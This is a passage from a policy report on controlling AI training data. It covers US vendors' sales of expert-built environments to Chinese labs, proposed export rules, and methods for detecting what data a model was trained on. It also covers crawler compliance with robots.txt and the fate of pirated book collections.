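If this argument is right, controlling data by volume is difficult, because a small amount of the right data can replace a lot of scale. Data then matters more, but an inspector has less of it to look for. Control looks more promising where the right data is expensive to make and only a few firms make it well.

### The market for expert work

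*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that this is now true of the data behind AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Developers used to collect most of their data from the internet. Now they also pay specialist firms billions of dollars a year, much of it for reinforcement-learning environments. To make an environment, a firm has to build the software that the model will operate, the tasks and the automatic scoring.

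The work takes a lot of skilled labour. For one recent set of tests, the American vendor Mercor brought in 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience, including former management consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. They spent five to ten days each building imaginary companies with internal files and working software. Dagher cites an Epoch AI estimate that a faithful copy of a workplace chat program like Slack costs around $300,000.

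A fairly small number of tasks can noticeably improve a model's performance. In September 2026, Mercor published a guide describing how specialists had written 1,928 tasks to further train a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor was advertising its own product, so this is probably one of its better results.

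Dagher's case for control depends on how few firms can produce good training data. Dagher cites an unattributed industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality as production grew. Experts were not especially hard to find, but managing them and checking their work was difficult. A faulty environment teaches a model the wrong things and can ruin a training run, so developers are reluctant to try an unknown supplier.

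Vendors charge four to five times as much for an environment if they promise not to sell it to anyone else. Dagher takes this as a sign of how much developers value data that their competitors lack. But the premium also reflects the sales a vendor gives up, since it could otherwise sell the same product again at almost no extra cost. EconoTimes reports that vendors adapt and reuse environments and offer standard data sets to several buyers. An environment sold exclusively is still non-rival, and it is scarce because of a contract.

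The evidence on sales to China is thinner than Dagher's summary suggests. Dagher writes that the six top Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year with US data companies. The figure seems to come from Forbes, which put it at about $500 million. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard the estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. Even if it is accurate, it averages a little over $80 million per lab. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that each leading US lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such services by September 2025.

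There is better evidence that some trade exists. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied and that not all nine necessarily sold environments. However, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Dagher quotes industry analysts who believe that environments from another US vendor, Surge AI, account for much of the improvement in two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The analysts do not say how much each model would have improved without the environments.

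### Extending a rule on personal data

The United States already restricts sales of some data to China. In February 2024, President Biden signed an executive order that treated bulk purchases of Americans' personal data by "countries of concern" as a threat to national security. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. By April 2025, the Justice Department had written the detailed rules, called the Data Security Program. Under these rules, a data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company risks civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

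The program does not cover most of what Mercor and its competitors sell. Section 202.249 excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. A simulated bank with invented customers contains no personal data, so a vendor can sell it to a Chinese lab without breaking this rule.

Dagher would close the gap with a new executive order and a new Justice Department rule on "covered AI development services". The rule would list the kinds of data it covered, from environments to expert-written examples of reasoning, and name the Chinese developers that vendors could not supply. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owned the customer and what model the data would train. The vendor would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. Hausenloy and colleagues also want vendors to check their customers, but Dagher adds the list of banned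 buyers.

The word "services" has a legal purpose. The US Constitution protects free speech, and a provision called the Berman Amendment stops presidents from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials". Dagher thinks the rule could survive challenges on both grounds if it covered only custom work for a client and exempted public data sets. The exemption would also limit the rule to what the government can realistically withhold, which is the labour and know-how of a few American companies, and leave web text and published environments alone.

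Dagher argues that enforcement should be easier than for most data because vendors have only a handful of customers, all well known. Mercor's accounts support this for now. According to documents obtained by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). But Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries. Checking who is really behind each purchase would then take more work.

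Dagher also counts on whistleblowers. US law offers people who report IEEPA violations 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, paid from a pool of $300 million, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might come forward. Some data would still get through. Dagher replies that smugglers get chips through too, and nobody takes this as a reason to export the best chips freely. The comparison is fair in principle, but a single leaked environment could serve every lab in China, unlike a smuggled chip.

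The idea has political support. Representative Michael McCaul has warned data vendors to stop working for China if they want US government contracts. The Global Times commentary *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily Online, 2026) objects that one of these companies earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. That figure may help McCaul's case, since it suggests that a ban would cost the company little. Mercor, however, plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy American models.

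A ban on sales would also leave other ways to get the data. Hovde warned in 2025 that foreign investors in American data companies might gain access to valuable data, and wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, to monitor the sector.

### Could China replace the vendors?

A ban would achieve little if Chinese labs could easily buy the same work at home, but Dagher thinks they can't. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai has complained that the country's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one.

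By autumn, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly seeking about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. The boom in AI data companies reached China about half a year after Silicon Valley, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Chinese suppliers can ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a piece of work.

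High valuations do not prove that the data is good. 虎嗅 also describes developers blacklisting suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Another Chinese company, a rival to Surge AI, reached a $1 billion valuation on only $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Mercor takes in $30 million in less than two weeks. So the American vendors probably still have a large lead, but a ban would give their Chinese competitors a protected market, much as chip controls have strengthened the case for a Chinese chip industry.

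Dagher argues, as a fallback, that even if China could make equivalent data, doing so would use scarce compute. Vendors use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, and Mercor's chief executive has said that it spends more on this than on its employees. But most of the experts are contractors, and 茄子 reports that Mercor pays them around two-thirds of its revenue. Its biggest cost is therefore still expert time, which chip controls don't make scarce in China.

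According to reports that Dagher cites, China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad. In October 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* described draft export rules that also cover chip design and large computing clusters. Dagher takes the consultations as a sign that China sees training data as a strategic asset, but they don't show that officials have found a reliable way to protect it.

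### Stocks and flows

Governments can also trade data. *The Data Crunch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, suggests that chips may be less scarce over the next five years than over the last five. If so, the United States might find opportunities in securing high-quality data sets, including through trade deals. Countries that own such data would want something in return, such as access to the best American models.

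In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the blogger guywj argues that how long data owners keep their bargaining power depends on whether their data is a stock or a flow. A stock is a fixed collection, such as an archive of satellite images. Its owner can bargain only until handing it over. Once the developer has trained a model on it, the model retains what it learned, and the owner has nothing left to withhold. A flow is data that keeps arriving and changing, so the developer has to come back for more, and the owner can then set new terms or stop the supply.

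Ukraine's drone footage is the best example of data used as leverage. Ukraine has let American AI companies train on millions of combat videos, but it streams the footage to them instead of handing over copies. New footage arrives constantly, and old footage loses value as both sides change their tactics. A model trained on videos from 2023 is much less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025. A centre in the defence ministry controls all access and can restrict or end it, so the companies have a reason to stay on good terms with Ukraine.

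Few data sets have both a steady flow of new data and a single holder who can withhold it. Factory sensors produce data continuously, but thousands of companies own them and nobody can bargain for the whole. The Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that made Google DeepMind's AlphaFold possible, was very useful because scientists around the world contributed to it, and for the same reason no country can withhold it. Britain's National Health Service has both a steady flow of patient records and legal custody of them. Yet guywj suspects that a developer could learn so much from one bulk transfer that it would not need an update for years.

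A data owner's leverage also depends on the stage of AI development. An owner who supplies data for pretraining loses most of that leverage when the run ends. One who supplies data for fine-tuning keeps some, because the developer comes back from time to time. The owner has the most leverage when a finished model has to look things up in a live database for every answer, because the owner never hands over the data. But that gives the owner control over how well a model works in a particular setting, and much less over whether someone can train it.

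Expert-built environments fall between a stock and a flow. A lab that has bought a simulated bank can keep using it, but the business as a whole is closer to a flow. Dagher describes labs testing their models, finding what they still can't do, and going back to the vendors for new environments to fix it. A US ban would cut Chinese labs off from new environments, but they would keep the ones they had already bought and every model they had trained on them. A ban could therefore be quite useful to a government that wants to slow a competitor, but it would help prevent a particular dangerous model only if the developer still needed new environments to build it.

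## Can outsiders see training data being held or used?

A government that bans the sale or use of certain data needs a way to tell when a developer breaks the rule. Inspectors could look for the data where the developer stores it, or for traces of it in the finished model. Both are much harder than finding a large data centre.

### Three hard drives and 29,000 chips

The 18 trillion tokens of text in the textbook run of 10^26 FLOP take up roughly 70 terabytes:

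18 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 72 × 10^12 bytes

Three 24-terabyte hard drives can hold that much text without compression. They fit in a shoebox and draw about 30 watts in total. A developer who follows recent practice and trains a smaller model on 59 trillion tokens needs ten drives. Video takes up far more space than text, but ten petabytes would still fit on about 420 drives, which fill a rack or two.

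The computation takes up much more room. Sastry and colleagues assumed that H100 chips reach 30% of their peak speed, which gave 39,000 chips, but a well-run project gets about 40%. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip with a peak of 990 trillion operations a second then performs:

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 29,000 chips. With eight chips and 10 kilowatts per server, they draw about 37 megawatts, or about 40 with cooling. That is more than a million times the power the three drives need.

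Newer chips would make the cluster smaller. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations a second in the same number format, so the same calculation gives about 13,000 chips, drawing around 23 megawatts before cooling. Developers can roughly double the speed again by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. That would reduce the cluster to about 6,500 chips and 11 or 12 megawatts, which would still require an industrial power supply.

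### Getting a corpus without being noticed

A developer can't buy thousands of chips or connect them to the grid without involving other companies, but it can get a corpus while involving hardly anyone. Copying text from websites leaves a record in each site's logs, but other people have already collected and cleaned much of the web and posted the results for anyone to download. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens, most of what the example needs. The sources behind OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, include filtered web pages, computer code, academic papers and encyclopedias (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *OLMo-Detect*). Other collections circulate without the owners' permission, such as Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books shared by torrent (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of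 (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*).

Downloading 72 terabytes takes about a week over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection. A film studio or a hospital may well store as much. Encryption hides a drive's contents from anyone without the key. An inspector who already suspects a building could search it, but nothing about the drives would lead an inspector there.

Outsiders can more easily check developers' own documents. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used them in *Model Maps* to trace by hand what went into 15 families of models. They recorded 2,778 links between models, data sets and other sources, some of them nine steps back from the finished model. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its technical report that an early version of Claude 4 had accidentally been trained on false statements generated by Claude 3. But this method depends on what developers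 publish, and Hong and colleagues note that developers do not always disclose their sources.

### Guessing from a model's behaviour

Someone with access to the finished model can try to guess from its behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. It relies on training reducing a model's errors on the training text, often by slightly more than on similar text outside the training data. The simplest test measures the model's error on the text and flags it if the error is low enough.

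A low error can also mean that the text is easy to predict, like a standard legal notice. Better tests are designed to correct for this. One compares the error with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since predictable text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, because memorization should make the most difference there.

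Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Early papers reported high scores, but many of their tests were detecting something other than whether a text was in the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. Other researchers found that a simple classifier beat the best published method on this benchmark by looking only at the words, with no access to the model. It caught 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

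Recent evaluations have removed such clues. Wang and colleagues took models from partway through training and compared texts the models had already processed with texts that came later in the training order. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, the two groups were otherwise alike. Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests on OLMo 2, matching the groups by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) studied post-training data by training their own model on more than 2.5 million examples and holding others back for comparison.

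In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a method that needed much more computing power. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the texts. For any text, they could then see how models behaved with and without it in their training data, and check which group the suspect model resembled.

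| Evaluation | What it tested | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pretraining text, models of up to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.51 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Pretraining text processed once, models of up to 1 billion parameters | Just under 0.70 |
| Shi and colleagues | Data from all stages, models of 1 to 32 billion parameters | 0.68 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Post-training data, a model of 7 billion parameters | 0.56 on average |

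These scores are far too low to support an accusation. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 training texts and 1,000 other texts on the largest model in Wang and colleagues' results table, and sets the cut-off so that the test wrongly flags only 10 of the other texts. The six methods would each catch between 6 and 16 of the 1,000 training texts, about as many as guessing would.

The stronger method of Hayes and colleagues beats guessing, but an inspector could hardly use it on a frontier model, because training 128 reference models of the same size would take more than a hundred times the compute of the run under investigation. The attack worked better when text was repeated. On a small model, its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model made two passes over half as much text. Since developers now often repeat their best sources, those sources may be easier to detect than single-pass experiments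 suggest.

The type of data also matters. In the better-performing tests that Shi and colleagues ran, collections of specially written mathematics problems averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 for everything else. This is encouraging for tracing the purpose-built data that vendors sell. Average scores hardly improved as models grew from 13 to 32 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their best test scored 0.76 on general questions after supervised fine-tuning, but 0.49 on those from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning pushes a model to imitate a fixed answer, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so the original task leaves less trace. If the same is true of the reinforcement-learning environments in which American vendors specialise, the US government would struggle to show that a Chinese model had trained in one. The two evaluations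 conflict on one point, because Shi and colleagues found that some mathematics problems from OLMo 2's reinforcement learning were very easy to detect, at 0.90. OLMo 2 had also trained on problems from the same collection at an earlier stage, which may explain the high score.

Small experiments can make a test for training data look more reliable than it is on larger datasets. When Zhang and colleagues increased a training set from 20,000 examples to a million, the score of one test fell from 0.93 to 0.52, although the examples they were looking for were in the data every time. Setting the cut-off is also difficult, because an inspector rarely has a labelled sample of the right kind to tune it on. In a small-scale trial, cut-offs tuned on mathematics questions classified 59% of programming tasks correctly, compared with 70% for cut-offs tuned on programming tasks.

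Most of these tests also need the probabilities that the model gives to each token, which companies with closed models often withhold. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates them from the text a model produces, and reports results as good as those of many tests that use the real probabilities. This solves the access problem, but the real probabilities are often not enough to show whether a text was in the training data. Even a perfect test could only check texts that the inspector already had, and could not list what else the model was trained on.

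### Testing a whole data set

A tester can get a stronger signal by pooling many texts, just as a thousand coin tosses can reveal a slight bias that one toss cannot. Dataset inference does this by comparing the model's behaviour on a suspect data set with its behaviour on a reference set that was not in the training data. The two sets need to be alike in every other way.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. The most established one worked well when the reference set was a close match, but less well with standard benchmarks. It wrongly identified all three sizes of OLMo 2 as having trained on parts of two benchmarks, probably because the reference questions differed slightly in style or difficulty. It also missed a set of medical exam questions in all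 seven medical models that had trained on them.

The main difficulty is getting a matched reference set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that data owners seldom set one aside, and proposes generating it with a model. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 documents from each collection, the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases, which is worse than chance. With a generator trained on nearly the full collections, it was right in 23. The third method checks whether showing the model another example from the same data set improves its predictions, on the theory that the example won't help if the model was already trained on that data. It couldn't distinguish the parts of a collection used in training from the unused parts.

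*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) reports better results using only the text a model produces. The tester fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on part of the suspect data and measures how much its answers change. The method works only if the company lets outsiders fine-tune its model, and the tester still needs some data that the model has definitely not trained on.

### Planted markers

Data owners can make detection easier by altering their data before they release it. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several rephrased versions of a text, publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model later predicts the public version noticeably better than the private ones, the model probably trained on it. The private versions give the owner a matched set for comparison, which owners usually lack. The tester still needs to measure the model's prediction error.

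In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) use only a model's output to detect whether it was trained on a particular data set. They first choose random pairs of words and lightly edit the data set so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then check whether the model's writing also pairs them more often. Because the pairs are random, they can calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance. In fine-tuning experiments with four models and three data sets, that probability was below 1%, and the method still worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the training tokens.

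These markers are harder to remove than a canary token because they are spread through ordinary wording, but a developer could probably weaken them by having a model rewrite the text. They are also easier to detect after fine-tuning than after pretraining, where one data set makes up a much smaller share of the corpus. The bigger limitation is that markers must be added before data is released, so they can help a vendor who is about to sell a new data set but cannot help trace the many unmarked copies that people have already downloaded.

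### Memorised passages

Extraction gives the most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. The tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. A long match is very unlikely to be luck. Even if a model gives each correct token a 90% probability, the chance of getting 50 in a row is only about 0.5%.

Cooper and colleagues used this approach on 200 books from Books3 and 14 models with downloadable weights. They calculated the probability, at short intervals through each book, that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It could produce nearly all of the Harry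 Potter novel from the book's first few words.

Closed models can reveal their training data too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered book text from four commercial models, usually 10% of a book or less but sometimes nearly all of it.

Extraction therefore produces few false accusations but misses most of the data, so a developer may have trained on a book even if its model reproduces none of it. When a model reproduces a famous book, the match does not show which copy the developer used, because people quote such books all over the web. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily membership inference could detect it, so one test may detect a text that the other misses.

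### Proving what went into a model

Another approach is to make the developer prove what data it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a proof a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives an inspector its data, its training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector checks whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

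The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and sees whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. This takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues add a lighter test based on memorization. Just after a model trains on a batch of text, it predicts that batch unusually well, but the effect fades. An inspector can look for this pattern using 1% of the data. The lighter tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, equivalent to about 380 of the 29,000 H100s in the example.

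A dishonest developer might also try to invent a harmless data set that appears to lead to the same model. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate a hash of the training data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. False data would change both and so would no longer fit the checkpoints.

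Choi and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on a model with 124 million parameters. The scheme detected records that joined two separate runs and records with made-up checkpoints. It also detected a developer secretly adding code equal to 5% of the data in one of 18 segments, because the extra training changed the weights by a suspicious amount. Repeating that segment confirmed the problem. But smaller additions could go undetected, so the scheme is better at checking the bulk of a corpus than at finding a small dangerous data set. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until training is under way. This gap is more serious than it was in 2023 because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning.

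The scheme also depends on the developer's cooperation. Companies do not want to hand over their data and weights, and rival governments would be even less willing. Shavit had already discussed this problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which makes checking training records part of a wider system for monitoring chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating small parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, using a protected record of what the chips have done. It estimates that this is one to five years away.

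Trusted premises do not rule out forged records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a developer could submit fake training code that just copies in finished weights hidden in the "data". Inspectors could look for such tricks, but they would also want to limit the compute available for preparing a forgery. That would require monitoring the developer's chips to make sure it was not running other large computations in secret.

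Some proposals would build the record-keeping into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a design called FlexHEG, which puts an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to record what the chips do, including hashes of the training data. A hash can confirm that the developer used the declared file, but inspectors would still have to read the file to learn what it contains. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a computation took place without revealing anything else about it, but such proofs are still too inefficient for training runs of this size.

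All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing about the training run. A developer training in secret would not hand over any records, and inspectors would have to find the chips before they could ask about the data.

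## Can data be withheld once it exists?

A government that cannot see who holds a data set might still try to keep people from getting it. Its success depends mostly on how closely the owner guarded the data from the start. Web pages are the hardest to withhold, because their owners publish them for anyone to read. Book publishers and researchers often object to copying but have already lost control of the files. Data vendors' work is the easiest to withhold, because they show it only to paying customers.

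### The web as a download

Most public text corpora start from Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its crawler, a program that moves from page to page and saves each one, collects billions of pages for a typical release. Other groups then extract the text, remove duplicates and filter out junk. Hugging Face made FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, this way. Together AI released RedPajama-V2, with about 30 trillion tokens, in 2023, and a group of university and industry researchers released DCLM-Pool, with 240 trillion, in 2024.

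DCLM-Pool has more than 13 times the 18 trillion tokens used in the textbook run of 10^26 FLOP, but most of its text is poor, and its makers kept only about 4 trillion tokens after filtering. The public corpora also overlap because they draw on the same crawls, so adding up their sizes would count many pages several times. Even so, a developer who combines a few of them and trains on the best text more than once should have roughly enough for the textbook run.

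*We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) estimates that Hugging Face alone hosted nearly a petabyte of data sets, equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of text and images. In 2024, 83% of the data sets on the site had fewer than 100 downloads. The maker of one of these might still be able to withdraw it before many copies exist, but it is too late to do so for the popular corpora, which are the ones a developer would want.

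### Asking crawlers to stay away

Website owners who don't want AI companies to train on their pages usually rely on robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers should stay away from which parts of the site. The convention dates from 1994. The file doesn't block crawlers, so each crawler's operator decides whether to obey it.

Owners began using these signs against AI companies soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply well-known training corpora, including C4, which Google researchers had built from Common Crawl. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions covered at least 5% of the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service, which a crawler can't read as easily, restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

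These restrictions had no effect on C4. Its pages come from a crawl in April 2019, about four years before most of the restrictions, and anyone can still download the whole corpus, so no developer has to collect it again. The figures measure how much text a law-abiding developer would lose if it did have to.

Most website owners have not opted out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found opt-out rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Large, professionally run sites opt out far more often. Lawenda cites an earlier finding that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Another comparison found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation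 sites. A developer who respects opt-outs therefore loses little of the web by volume, but much of the reliable reporting.

More than 70% of opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists came from the default settings of companies that host websites or online shops, rather than from a choice by the site's owner. At companies that opted customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the signal, compared with at most 2.1% where customers had to switch it on themselves. A government could therefore get a large number of sites to opt out by persuading a handful of hosting companies to change a setting. This is the closest thing to a chokepoint on the open web, although an opt-out is only a request.

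In the European Union, a rights holder's request not to have their content mined has some legal weight. EU law lets people mine any content they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved it in a machine-readable way, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. The rule mainly affects companies that want to sell their models in Europe.

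### Do the crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt at Duke University. They changed the robots.txt file of a busy university website every two weeks, starting with almost no restrictions and ending with a ban on nearly all crawlers. A crawler may always read robots.txt itself, so under the ban they scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to that file. A crawler that requested nothing else would score 100%.

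| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | Score under the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 2.8% |
| HeadlessChrome | Anyone (free software) | Unknown | 1.1% |

The leading American AI companies did well in this test, but not in every version of it. When the file still allowed crawlers into one part of the site, only 30.5% of GPTBot's requests followed the rules. Some crawlers may have missed the changes, since 15 of the 47 that Kim and colleagues tracked during the total ban never opened the file.

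The table also identifies crawlers only by the names they gave themselves. An operator can give its crawler another crawler's name, so a few of the bad scores may belong to impostors. It can also give no recognisable name. Scrapers use HeadlessChrome, an ordinary web browser that runs without a screen, to pass as human visitors. Its score is probably the best guide to how a developer intent on ignoring the rules would behave.

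Site owners can go further and block crawlers. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether it should block AI crawlers. Other sites block particular internet addresses or make visitors solve puzzles. Scrapers can switch addresses, and AI systems have become good at the puzzles, but these measures still slow down someone who wants billions of pages.

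Site owners who block crawlers may also lose visitors from search, because some crawlers have mixed uses, such as gathering pages for both a search engine and AI training. According to *terms.txt* (2026), mixed-use crawlers made more than a third of the crawler requests that could be classified. The risk of losing visitors may partly explain why OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that robots.txt files most often ban by name and also most often explicitly allow.

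Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows robots.txt. Lawenda found evidence of this in Slovakia, where lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs because sites that had banned CCBot were absent. But among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland banned CCBot. If a site bans OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot, its pages still go into Common Crawl, where OpenAI or anyone else can download them.

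In discussing data owners' bargaining power, guywj distinguishes the stock of data from the flow. Blocking can reduce the flow of new pages, but it doesn't affect the stock of pages already copied. Losing new pages matters to a company whose chatbot has to know last month's news, but much less to a developer who wants a model to learn English, programming or chemistry, since the copied pages are good enough for that.

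### Books3 and the shadow libraries

Books have stronger legal protection than web pages. Their publishers sell them and can sue anyone who copies them without permission. But nearly every popular book is available from a shadow library, a website that gives away pirated books and papers.

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser created Books3 by taking nearly 200,000 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and converting them to plain text. He posted them so that independent researchers would have the kind of data that large companies had. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included the books in a public corpus called the Pile. Meta then used the books to train its first LLaMA model. In August 2023 the site that hosted the main copy removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. By then people had been downloading Books3 for almost three years. Cooper and colleagues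 were still able to use 200 of its books for their 2025 experiments on memorisation.

According to a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company downloaded Books3 in early 2021. It later took at least five million books from Library Genesis, one of the oldest shadow libraries, and at least two million from a group called Pirate Library Mirror. That group had copied the collection of another shadow library, Z-Library, a few months before US authorities seized Z-Library's web addresses in November 2022, and the seizure did not affect the copy.

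### What the Anthropic settlement changed

Authors sued Anthropic and lost on the main issue, which was whether it could train a model on their books without permission. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use under US copyright law. Anthropic's mistake was to build a permanent library of pirated copies, for which it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

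Anthropic's settlement made piracy expensive for companies within reach of a US court. The company also had to destroy the files it had downloaded. Any American company considering using a shadow library can now use the settlement to estimate what it might have to pay.

However, the settlement covered only Anthropic's past conduct. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model, and the shadow libraries still offer the same books to everyone else. A developer in a country whose courts ignore American copyright claims would not have to pay for using them.

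The case did not give authors a way to keep their books out of training either. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup found this lawful. If other courts agree, a developer can use almost any book for the price of a second-hand copy and some scanning. They may not, since another California judge wrote the same month that training on books without permission will often be illegal. Even a ruling for the authors would decide only who has to pay and whom authors can sue.

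### Data sets whose makers took them back

Shadow libraries may be an unfair test, because pirates want their files to spread. Researchers who regret publishing a data set are at least trying to get it out of circulation.

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. It had gathered the images from the web without asking those people. The company took the collection down in June 2019, days after the Financial Times reported that companies were using it, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Quietly Deletes Largest Public Face Recognition Data Set*. Also in 2019, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version as training data for a face-recognition contest, according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020).

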